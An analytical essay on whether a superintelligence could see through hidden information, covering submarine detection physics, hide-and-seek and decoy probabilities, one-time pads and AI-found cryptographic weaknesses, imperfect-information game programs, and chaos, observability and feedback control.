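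Clouds also block lasers. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for a clear day, but the sky would have to be clear above every submarine. If ten widely scattered boats are each under clear sky half the time, independently of one another, all ten are under clear sky at once about 0.1% of the time. Waiting is more plausible against boats that patrol a single sea, where they all have similar weather.

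Magnetic sensors measure how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. This distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor that is ten times more sensitive detects it only about 2.2 times as far away. Stefanick gives a range of about 1 kilometre for existing sensors and reports a claim of 6 kilometres for new quantum ones. A sixfold increase in range takes a 216-fold gain in sensitivity, and a more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural variation in the field. An MIT bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, concludes that separating the target from this variation is still a problem, and that quantum sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to destabilise nuclear deterrence.

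Pimpale also considers neutrinos, particles that every reactor emits and that no shielding can block. They pass through detectors almost as easily as through the sea, so the detectors have to be very large. One of the best known holds about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that a quantum effect might make detectors far smaller, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

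### Gains from analysis and gains from sensors

The terms of the sonar equation differ in how far better analysis can change them.

| Term | What determines it | What better analysis can do with the same sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | The submarine's design, upkeep and speed | Nothing |
| Transmission loss | Distance and the state of the water | Predict the loss, but not reduce it |
| Noise level | Weather, shipping and the listener's own machinery | Identify some noise sources and subtract them |
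| Array gain | The number and spacing of hydrophones | Approach the best gain that the array allows |
| Detection threshold | Processing, listening time and tolerance for errors | Lower it by using knowledge of the target and the sea |

Sensors can improve factors in detection that analysis does not change. Adding more sensors shortens the distance between a submarine and the nearest one, and longer arrays reject more noise, provided their hydrophones are close enough together. MIT engineers developing a seabed-mapping sonar from widely spaced units report that the gaps lower the signal-to-noise ratio and make it harder to reject noise from unwanted directions.

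Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many decibels a sensor could still gain from better processing. Stefanick expects this gain to be smaller than what submarine builders will gain by making their boats quieter. The published neural-network detectors that Stefanick reviewed still performed worse as the signal weakened, and the most successful ones combined learning with knowledge of ocean physics. These results describe existing software, so they don't set a ceiling for a superintelligence, which might model the sea far better. But the energy detector shows why better software cannot improve detection without limit.

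Even a moderate gain from better processing could matter. Stefanick models a simplified campaign in which ten attack submarines look for five missile submarines. The hunters know which area each boat is in, never miss one within a fixed distance, get no false alarms and meet no resistance. Because the boats keep moving, some enter water the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days. If better processing added 10 dB and so multiplied the detection range by 3.2, the chance after 60 days would rise to about 78 percent. That still wouldn't be enough for a disarming attack, because it includes cases where boats were found earlier in the campaign but have since got away.

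### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Australian National University, is the best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide. It concludes that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could pick out large objects such as submarines in the water. It predicts that better methods of hiding will reduce the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

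These probabilities came from expert judgements combined by software. In a workshop, the team listed relevant developments, such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors. Each started with a 50 percent chance of success because the team had no prior information about it. The experts then judged how strongly one development would drive another. Fields that had advanced rapidly for decades without slowing down got 90 percent, and those with steady progress got 75 percent. The team also drew opinions from a sample of papers, giving peer-reviewed ones a reliability of 95 percent.

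The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, and Bradbury and colleagues warn against reading scientific precision into the numbers. But the conclusion depends heavily on the experts' estimates. They gave 90 percent to each of two drivers of transparency, knowledge of ocean geography and the ability to integrate sensors, and 75 percent to the one factor that works against it, better hiding. Reversing these figures would have produced a more cautious forecast. The report does not calculate how many decibels a future sensor network would gain or a future submarine would take away. An earlier study in the same university series, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, had concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

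Most later technical assessments are closer to Friedman's view. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds it highly unlikely that a threat to these submarines will appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. An article from City St George's, a university in London, instead suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

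The agreement between Stefanick and Sanchez deserves more weight than the Australian percentages because both assess what particular sensors can do. But their forecasts also depend on assumptions about the pace of research. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help a navy guard its own waters before they help it search distant ones, and expects the US, China and Russia to improve at similar rates. A superintelligence controlled by one state could let that state improve faster than the others.

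### Whether cheap sensors would change the answer

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that the ocean will stay opaque enough to hide submarines. Winter-Levy addressed the strongest conventional case for AI, in which software combines faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites while underwater drones patrol continuously. Winter-Levy objected that the signals are very weak, the drones have little endurance, and full coverage could take millions of sensors, some in waters where the other side can sabotage them. The hunted state would also respond, for example with decoys. Winter-Levy relied partly on Stefanick's paper, so the interview and the paper are not independent evidence.

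Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that surveillance on the necessary scale has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military equipment, and cut the equipment's cost by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. In the longer essay, Pimpale estimates that such a state could build the system in two to four years, faster than its rival could redesign its submarines.

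Pimpale concedes that magnetic signals fade with the cube of distance, that clouds and sea ice block lasers, and that better sonar processing alone would probably leave submarines with their present advantage. The argument depends on combining several imperfect methods, with enough sensors for each.

The evidence for a tenfold fall in cost is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 percent on producing what they sell. If AI eliminated the first two costs and left production unchanged, total cost would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale argues that it might, because a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 while its parts may cost only a few thousand.

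A tenfold fall would also achieve less than it seems to. Ten times as many hydrophone stations in the same sea would be about 3.2 times closer together, so by the simple formula each submarine's sound would reach the nearest station 10 dB stronger. An energy detector would have to listen a hundred times longer to get the same gain, but making a submarine 10 dB quieter would cancel it. Redesigning submarines takes years, so a state that built its sensors quickly could have an advantage in the meantime.

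Stefanick imagines drones following submarines in a relay, with each drone handing over its target when its energy runs low. If drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres needs one for every 100 square kilometres, or 100,000 in all, plus many more in transit or under repair. Stefanick thinks even 10 kilometres is generous, because a signal loud enough to carry that far would probably alert the submarine. At 5 kilometres, the number rises to 400,000. Cheap manufacturing makes such fleets less unrealistic, but a signal would still have to be just as loud to carry a given distance.

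Winter-Levy and Lalwani both allow for surprises. Winter-Levy accepts that a breakthrough could temporarily let one side find the other's submarines, as the US could for part of the Cold War, and that AI might invent methods nobody has thought of. Pimpale's argument requires such a breakthrough, and requires the attacker to use it before the defender adapts. On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case about sensors that exist or are under development. Their case is weaker if one state gains a lead of many years, because most of the forecasts behind it assume that the defender keeps up.

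### Finding every boat at once

Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single boat probably gains nothing worthwhile. The attacker also needs to know where every boat is at the same time, because a boat moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres an hour after the last contact.

Suppose that ten boats are at sea and that the attacker's chance of knowing where each one is does not depend on the others.

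| Chance of locating each boat | Chance of locating all ten | Chance of missing no more than one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 95% | 60% | 91% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 99.9% |

Even with a 95 percent chance of locating each boat, which would be an extraordinary achievement, a plan that requires finding all ten would fail about four times in ten if the detections were independent. But they may be linked. If all the failures had a common cause, such as a storm that blinds every sensor, the attacker would tend to find either all of the boats or none. The chance of locating all ten is between 50 and 95 percent, depending on how the failures are linked.

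Pimpale answers that the attacker need not find every submarine. It could shoot down the missiles from a boat it missed, or cut the communications that carry the launch order. The last column of the table shows that an attacker who can tolerate one missed boat succeeds 91 percent of the time instead of 60. But missile defences would have to be far better than today's. Pimpale puts the present US system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, which would stop about 24 of the 200 warheads that one boat might launch.

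Whoever orders the attack would also have to believe the percentages. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. The attacker could partly check such a claim by counting the submarines in port from satellite images, to work out how many are at sea, and by flying its sensors over its own submarines to measure how often the sensors miss them. Neither check would show whether one of the ten tracks on the screen is a whale, or how well the sensors would detect a submarine whose crew had changed its habits.

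## Secrets, decoys and random hiding

A submarine crew that knows how its hunters search can change its route or routine in response, unlike the waves and passing ships that also make the submarine harder to hear. Anyone deliberately keeping a secret can adapt in the same way. Game theorists model this as a contest between a hider and a seeker, and in the simplest version even unlimited intelligence gives the seeker no advantage.

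### The hide-and-seek bound

A hider picks one of n places, and a seeker may look in k of them. If the hider picks at random, with every place equally likely, then

P(found) = k ÷ n

If a hider chooses among 100 places with equal probability, a seeker that can search 20 of them has a 20 percent chance of success. Cleverness doesn't improve the chance, because every set of 20 places is equally likely to contain the hider. The seeker can guarantee the same 20 percent against any hider by choosing its places at random. If it searched in a fixed pattern, a hider who had learned the pattern could always avoid it.

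Real hiders seldom choose so evenly. Suppose a hider spends half its nights in ten favourite places and spreads the rest evenly over the other 90. A seeker who has noticed this looks in the ten favourites and ten others, and finds the hider 56 percent of the time. Records can also give a hider away. A fuel receipt that narrows 100 places to 25 provides two bits and raises the seeker's chance from 20 to 80 percent. A better analyst can improve the seeker's chances a lot in these cases, because someone has to notice the habit or find the one useful receipt among millions.

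People are also bad at choosing randomly without help. They tend to avoid repeating themselves, so a seeker can skip last night's hiding place. Rolling dice easily fixes this, even for a hider who is less clever than the seeker. But dice don't remove evidence of where the hider went, such as a fuel receipt.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A case from October 2026 shows how much poor randomness can reveal. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign and encrypt data. A published number called a seed determined part of each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some cryptographers suspected that it had picked them to produce curves that only it could break. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that they had some reason for suspicion,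 because the NSA did put a backdoor into a different standard.

The best available account of the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him as recalling that the seeds were made from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody found the sentence, even after the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty in 2023. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the story. Claude found in under 30 minutes that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the bounty's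 founder confirmed this with a separate program.

A 160-bit seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, far too many for any computer to try. But 1997 and 1998, when the NSA made the seeds, contain only about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could also have chosen among the first 16 usable outputs for each second, there would be only about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits. This also largely clears the NSA, because the most worrying trick cryptographers had described would have needed about 70 bits of freedom.

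The seeds had been public for 26 years, and the searchers lacked only the right hypothesis. The only witness had misremembered, which misled them. If the NSA had generated the seeds by rolling dice, they would have contained no trace of their origin for Claude to find. The solution has a gap, because the method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. Cook adds that the search relied heavily on brute force, and that finding where a public number came from is different from breaking encryption.

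### Perfect secrecy

For messages, the counterpart of hiding by dice is the one-time pad. The sender and the receiver share a random key as long as the message, and use it only once. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each key letter to the matching message letter, and subtracts 26 if the sum exceeds 25. The key QLWX turns the message EAST into ULOQ. An eavesdropper who sees ULOQ faces these possibilities, among many others:

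| Possible message | Key that would turn it into ULOQ |
|---|---|
| EAST | QLWX |
| WEST | YHWX |
| HOME | NXCM |
| STAY | CSOS |

There are 456,976 possible keys, all equally likely, and exactly one of them turns any given four-letter message into ULOQ. ULOQ is therefore equally probable whatever the sender wrote, and seeing it doesn't change the odds between any two messages. If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that EAST was 90 percent likely, it is still 90 percent likely. The mutual information between the message and what the eavesdropper sees is zero, so no reasoner can learn anything about the message from it. Shannon published the general proof in 1949.

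The proof fails if the sender uses a key twice. Subtracting one coded message from the other then cancels the key and leaves the difference between two ordinary texts, from which a patient analyst can often work out both texts. US codebreakers read parts of many Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued some key pages twice. An eavesdropper can also steal the key, or learn something from when a message was sent and how long it was.

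### Secrecy that rests on hard computation

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Sharing such keys is impractical for billions of people who have never met, so the internet relies on a weaker kind of secrecy. Users publish numbers from which an eavesdropper could in principle calculate their private keys. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes longer. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no published method for ordinary computers can recover them in a useful time.

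In this case the eavesdropper already has all the information needed to work out the secret and lacks only a fast enough method. Nobody has proved that every method must be slow, so no known hard limit stops a better mathematician from finding a fast one.

AI systems have begun to test that protection. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Another improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

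The December findings did concern cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, working independently on tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government, but named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

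Cryptographers trust a system when able people have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI call such attempts best practice, but failed attacks are mainly evidence about what attackers of the same ability can do. Two companies separately found weaknesses, which suggests that human cryptographers had left considerable room for better attacks, though outsiders can't judge how much until the details are published. The same doubt applies to the post-quantum standards, which also depend on problems that are hard to compute. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, sees an advantage in the timing, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and, unless AI undermines all the hard problems, those that survive its attacks will deserve more confidence.

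Switching encryption algorithms protects future messages, but not those that someone has already recorded and can decode later. A plan that depends on a superintelligence being unable to read encrypted traffic is therefore unreliable, unless the traffic uses one-time pads.

### Decoys and mobile launchers

Hiding a large object follows the same logic, but there is no proof that it will work. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that can drive between hiding places. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani said the trucks shelter under netting and bridges and in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud cover.

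Sam Winter-Levy said in the same interview that the US probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and that AI trained on pictures of launchers could go through them. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would save warheads even if the AI could not pinpoint each truck. The defender can enlarge the area again with faster trucks. If a truck can drive in any direction, doubling its speed quadruples the area it could reach before a missile arrives.

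Repeated observations do not average out the errors caused by good decoys, or by the whales and wrecks that confuse sonar. Suppose that ten launchers move among 90 decoys, and that the attacker can destroy any 90 of the 100 vehicles. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, it has a 33 percent chance of destroying all ten launchers. If better analysis exposes four out of five decoys and never mistakes a launcher for one, 28 possible launchers remain and the attacker can destroy them all. The defender would then need 450 decoys in total to restore the original odds, though it could also try to make the launchers look like decoys.

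Analysis can distinguish a decoy from a real object only if the sensors record some difference between them. For example, an inflatable truck may be cooler than a real one, which an infrared camera could detect.

The hider can also spoil the data the seeker learns from. Winter-Levy made this point about missile defence, where software must tell warheads from decoys that cost much less than interceptors. States have good reason to keep their decoys secret. If they expect rivals to watch a missile test, they can also stage misleading behaviour so that the rivals' software learns the wrong patterns.

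Pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike feasible, argues that much of this may not matter. In peacetime Russia and China keep their launchers in known garrisons, so a surprise attack would not need to search for them. If the launchers had already dispersed, Pimpale expects satellites and image analysis to locate most of them, but grants that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. The side with better AI would also defeat each new countermeasure faster.

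The garrison argument is strong as long as the trucks stay in their garrisons, but a state that feared such an attack could keep some of them on the road at all times. AI would probably give the seeker the most help soon after a leap in analysis, while crews still follow old routines. Years of stored images and signals record habits that crews formed before anyone could analyse so much data. The hider cannot erase another state's archive, but it can change how its crews behave, for example by using AI to find patterns in its own traces and choosing routes at random. Winter-Levy notes that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. It is uncertain how much of the seeker's advantage these changes would remove, because trucks need roads, fuel and orders, and randomising all of these is expensive.

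### Winning without seeing the cards

A player can do well without learning the hidden fact. In a poker game with $100 in the pot, one player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and may bet another $100. If this player bets only with the good hand, the opponent folds to every bet, and the player wins $50 on average.

Now suppose the player also bets with half of the worthless hands, chosen at random, so that one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, which averages zero, the same as folding. The player now makes $75 on average whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the method exactly.

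A pair of strategies is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by being the only one to switch strategies. In a two-player game, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy at worst breaks even in the long run and profits from many of the opponent's mistakes. Poker programs try to approximate such a strategy.

Computer programs have played poker well enough to beat professionals. Poker players count winnings in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, and strong professionals win about 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). *DeepStack* (2017) reports that in late 2016 a program of that name played 33 professionals from 17 countries and won 49 big blinds per hundred hands. In 2017 another program, Libratus, beat four leading specialists by 14.7 big blinds per hundred over 120,000 hands, according to Communications of the ACM. Its designers, Brown and Sandholm,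 describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* one algorithm that computed a blueprint for the whole game and another that filled in the details. Other algorithms repaired weaknesses during the match. Every evening the professionals received a log of all the hands Libratus had held that day, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), so they could study its past choices but still could not see its cards in the hands to come.

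Pluribus extended this to six players. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus beat a group of 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands, though *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even with it. General-purpose language models were weaker. In tests that *PokerSkill* (May 2026) reports, the best of them, even with a library of poker advice, lost 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands to the specialised program GTO Wizard AI.

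Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways, while an opponent in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. A Stratego player learns the rank of an opponent's piece only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a program called DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform. The best human players stayed ahead of programs until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

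Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. One of its neural networks, trained on those games, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program draws likely arrangements from this network, plays out its options against each, and shifts towards the moves that do best on average.

Ataraxos's main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15 games against him, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games and knew that the program would not adapt. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

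Generals.io, an online war game, shows how a program can use leaked information. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, but a public scoreboard lists everyone's total land and army. If an opponent's army suddenly shrinks by 45 with no battle in sight, the opponent has probably lost those soldiers capturing a neutral castle. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) received a running history of these totals, from which it could infer hidden activity. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

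Those scores are far closer than in chess, where people hardly ever win a game against the best programs. Hidden information let the strongest human players win some games, though they lost the series. That difference matters when someone can try a plan only once. A program that wins 74 percent of its games, as this one did against the first of the two players, is clearly superior over 256 games, but a disarming nuclear attack with the same odds would fail about one time in four.

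Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on many strategic problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Stratego has exact rules, so Ataraxos could practise on millions of positions a second. Nobody has a comparably accurate simulator of a nuclear crisis, and the states involved would try to hide the facts needed to build one.

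## Why small errors limit prediction, and what feedback control can do

A system can be unpredictable even if its rules are simple and nobody is hiding information about it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they ruin any long forecast, however well the forecaster reasons. This limits anyone who can only watch the system, but someone who can keep measuring and correcting it may not need a long forecast.

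### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose that two copies of a chaotic system start in almost the same state. While the gap between them is small, it grows on average as

gap after time t = initial gap × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. It measures how fast the system amplifies small differences, and it is positive in a chaotic system. A forecaster who has the starting state slightly wrong is in effect following the wrong copy, so the error in the forecast grows at the same rate. The time T until it reaches the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate is

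T = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

If the tolerated error is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. T is shorter if the forecast must be more accurate.

If errors double every day, λ is 0.69 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerated one can predict about ten days ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends this to 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 30. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Better reasoning can reduce the initial error by combining several imperfect measurements, and it can correct mistakes in the model. It can't change λ, which is a property of the system.

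### Three-disk pinball

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 essay for AI Impacts analyses a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces among them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres.

Suppose that the ball's path is off by a small distance d. The ball then strikes the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface has turned by an angle of at least d ÷ R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d ÷ R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk,

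new error ≥ (2L ÷ R) × d = 5d

The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. The table shows how many bounces an error takes to reach 2 centimetres, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss.

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (a thick hair) | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres (a typical virus) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

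Each row is a thousandfold improvement on the one above and adds about four bounces. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, no matter how intelligent they are or how good their simulation and equipment are.

Twelve bounces is too low as a hard limit. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible error because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from determining both an object's position and its velocity exactly. But the principle restricts heavy objects far less than light ones. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the smallest error it allows at the next disk is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The formula then gives about 22 bounces. A real machine would probably fall well short of that, since the atoms in its disks vibrate with heat. The correction barely affects the argument,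 because a ten-million-fold gain in precision adds only ten bounces.

### From unpredictability to a ceiling on skill

Heninger argues that interacting with a chaotic system limits anyone's abilities, because without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". A superintelligence with sharper cameras or more precise machining might predict better than people after eight bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit.

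Heninger also raises the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They earn most of their points in the predictable parts of the board. Heninger thinks this supports his view, since skilled players have to avoid the chaos. Critics think it refutes him, because the players consistently do well in a game that nobody can predict.

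The critics are right about the score, because a player who catches the ball after every second bounce never has to predict more than two bounces. An error of 0.1 millimetres grows to 2.5 millimetres in that time, and catching the ball removes it. Such plans are not always available, however. Heninger suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back, and an opponent in a real conflict might also try to block such plans.

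Another objection is that the argument would also rule out human planning. Turbulent air is as chaotic for people as for a superintelligence, yet airlines keep to a timetable. The argument would show that a superintelligence could do little better than people only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown that they have, and continuing progress in science and engineering is evidence against it.

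Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that intelligence is still useful in chaotic systems. In simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion are often predictable even when the path is not, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But they note that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started.

### Observability and controllability

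Besides avoiding chaos, a planner can steer a chaotic system under conditions that the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out in the 1960s. As Liu and Barabási explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a system is controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its complete state.

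Suppose one valve feeds two tanks and always sends half of the water to each. Opening the valve raises both levels but never changes the difference between them, so the pair is not controllable. The pair can also fail to be observable. If the only instrument is a scale under both tanks, an operator can measure their total weight but can't work out how much water each tank holds, even from many readings. A cleverer operator couldn't solve either problem without more equipment, such as a second valve or a second scale.

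Kalman's test counts the independent directions in which the inputs can push the state, either directly or through the system's own motion. For a linear system with N state variables, where the matrix A describes the motion and B the effect of the inputs, these directions are the columns of

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

The system is controllable if and only if N of the columns are independent. The tanks are not controllable, because they have two levels but only one independent direction. A stick balanced on a palm has two state variables, the position of its top and its velocity. Moving the hand changes the velocity directly and the position through the velocity, which gives two independent directions, so the stick is controllable. It is also observable from its position alone, because successive positions give the velocity.

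Liu and Barabási point out that feedback control may fail if the controller cannot estimate even one state variable in real time. A system that passes both tests may still take more force or precision to control than anyone has.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

Chaos can make steering cheap, because a small push has large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that exploits this, which engineers call OGY after their initials. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if the state were exactly on them. They are unstable, so the system keeps passing close to one and drifting away again. The method has four steps:

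1. Record the motion and find a periodic orbit that would be useful.
2. Measure how quickly nearby states move away from it, and how a small change in some adjustable setting shifts them.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit by itself.
4. On every pass, adjust the setting just enough to push the state back towards the orbit.

The logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaos, shows how the nudges work:

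next x = r × x × (1 − x)

At r = 3.7825, x varies chaotically, although it would stay at 0.7356 if it started exactly there. A small deviation from that value changes sign and grows 1.78-fold at each step. In a simulation in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a controller acts only when x is between 0.725 and 0.745, and changes r by seven times the deviation. Since a small change in r changes the next x by 0.19 times as much, this correction offsets 1.36 of the 1.78. The deviation then shrinks to 0.42 times its size at each step, from 0.001 to about 0.0004 and then 0.0002. The controller never changes r by more than 2 percent. Touchette and Lloyd switched it on at step 50 and off at step 150, and the chaos then returned at once.

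Liu and Barabási describe a similar test on another chaotic formula, the Hénon map. The state wandered for 86 steps and came close enough to the target on the 87th, and the controller then kept it there by changing one setting by less than 1 percent. Experimenters have used the method on a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. They don't need the equations of motion, because they can learn the necessary nudges by watching the system. In a system that already had a stable rhythm, the same nudges could only shift that rhythm slightly.

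A learning program can find such nudges by trial and error. *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026) describes one that controlled the Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air that behaves chaotically. At each moment, the program could either raise one setting by 1 percent or leave it alone. Making the same choice every time leaves the system chaotic, but by switching between the two, the program kept it close to a regular orbit.

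A controller that uses only small nudges has to wait for the system to enter the region where those nudges work. For the logistic map, the controller acts in a region 0.02 wide, about a fiftieth of the range from 0 to 1, so x takes about 50 steps to land there. If a system had five independent variables and each had to be within a fiftieth of its range at the same moment, the wait would be about 300 million steps. Better reasoning about the dynamics can shorten the wait by finding nudges that move the state towards the region, but only if the controller can act over a wide enough range of states.

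### The data-rate theorem

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive measurement data. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, state it for a system in which errors grow by a factor A at each step. A controller can keep the error bounded if and only if it receives more than log₂ A bits per step. If the system is unstable in several independent directions, the required rate is the sum of the rates for those directions, and stable directions add nothing.

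In pinball, the error grows by a factor of at least five with each bounce, so keeping the ball on a chosen path takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new measurement per bounce. If the range of possible positions becomes five times as wide between bounces, the sensor has to show which fifth of that range the ball is in to bring the uncertainty back to where it was. The theorem is about linear systems, but a bounce is nearly linear for small errors.

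Small disturbances between bounces raise the requirement slightly. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if the sensor can send only a fixed number of different readings, the smallest number that suffices is the growth factor rounded down, plus one. For pinball, that number is six. The table assumes that a magnet can shift the ball between bounces and that disturbances move it by up to 0.1 millimetres each time.

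| Different readings per bounce | Bits | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | Grows by more than 25 percent per bounce |
| 5 | 2.3 | Grows by 0.1 mm per bounce |
| 6 | 2.6 | Stays within 0.6 mm |
| 10 | 3.3 | Stays within 0.2 mm |
| 20 | 4.3 | Stays within 0.13 mm |

Six readings are enough to keep the ball but five are not, and further readings bring smaller and smaller gains. Kostina and Hassibi found the same pattern in a different example. Raising the rate from about 1.4 to 4.3 bits per step greatly improved control, and raising it further made almost no difference.

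A forecaster and a feedback controller need roughly the same number of bits in total, about 232 for 100 bounces. The forecaster needs them all at launch, so it would have to know the ball's position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, far more precisely than physics allows. The controller collects them a few at a time, so a camera that resolves 0.2 millimetres is good enough.

Control is possible even with occasional large shocks. Kostina and colleagues designed a controller that receives only one bit per step, for systems in which errors grow by less than a factor of two at each step. The bit normally shows which side of the target the state is on, but sometimes it shows whether the state is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the state again. The method still works if a small fraction of the bits are lost.

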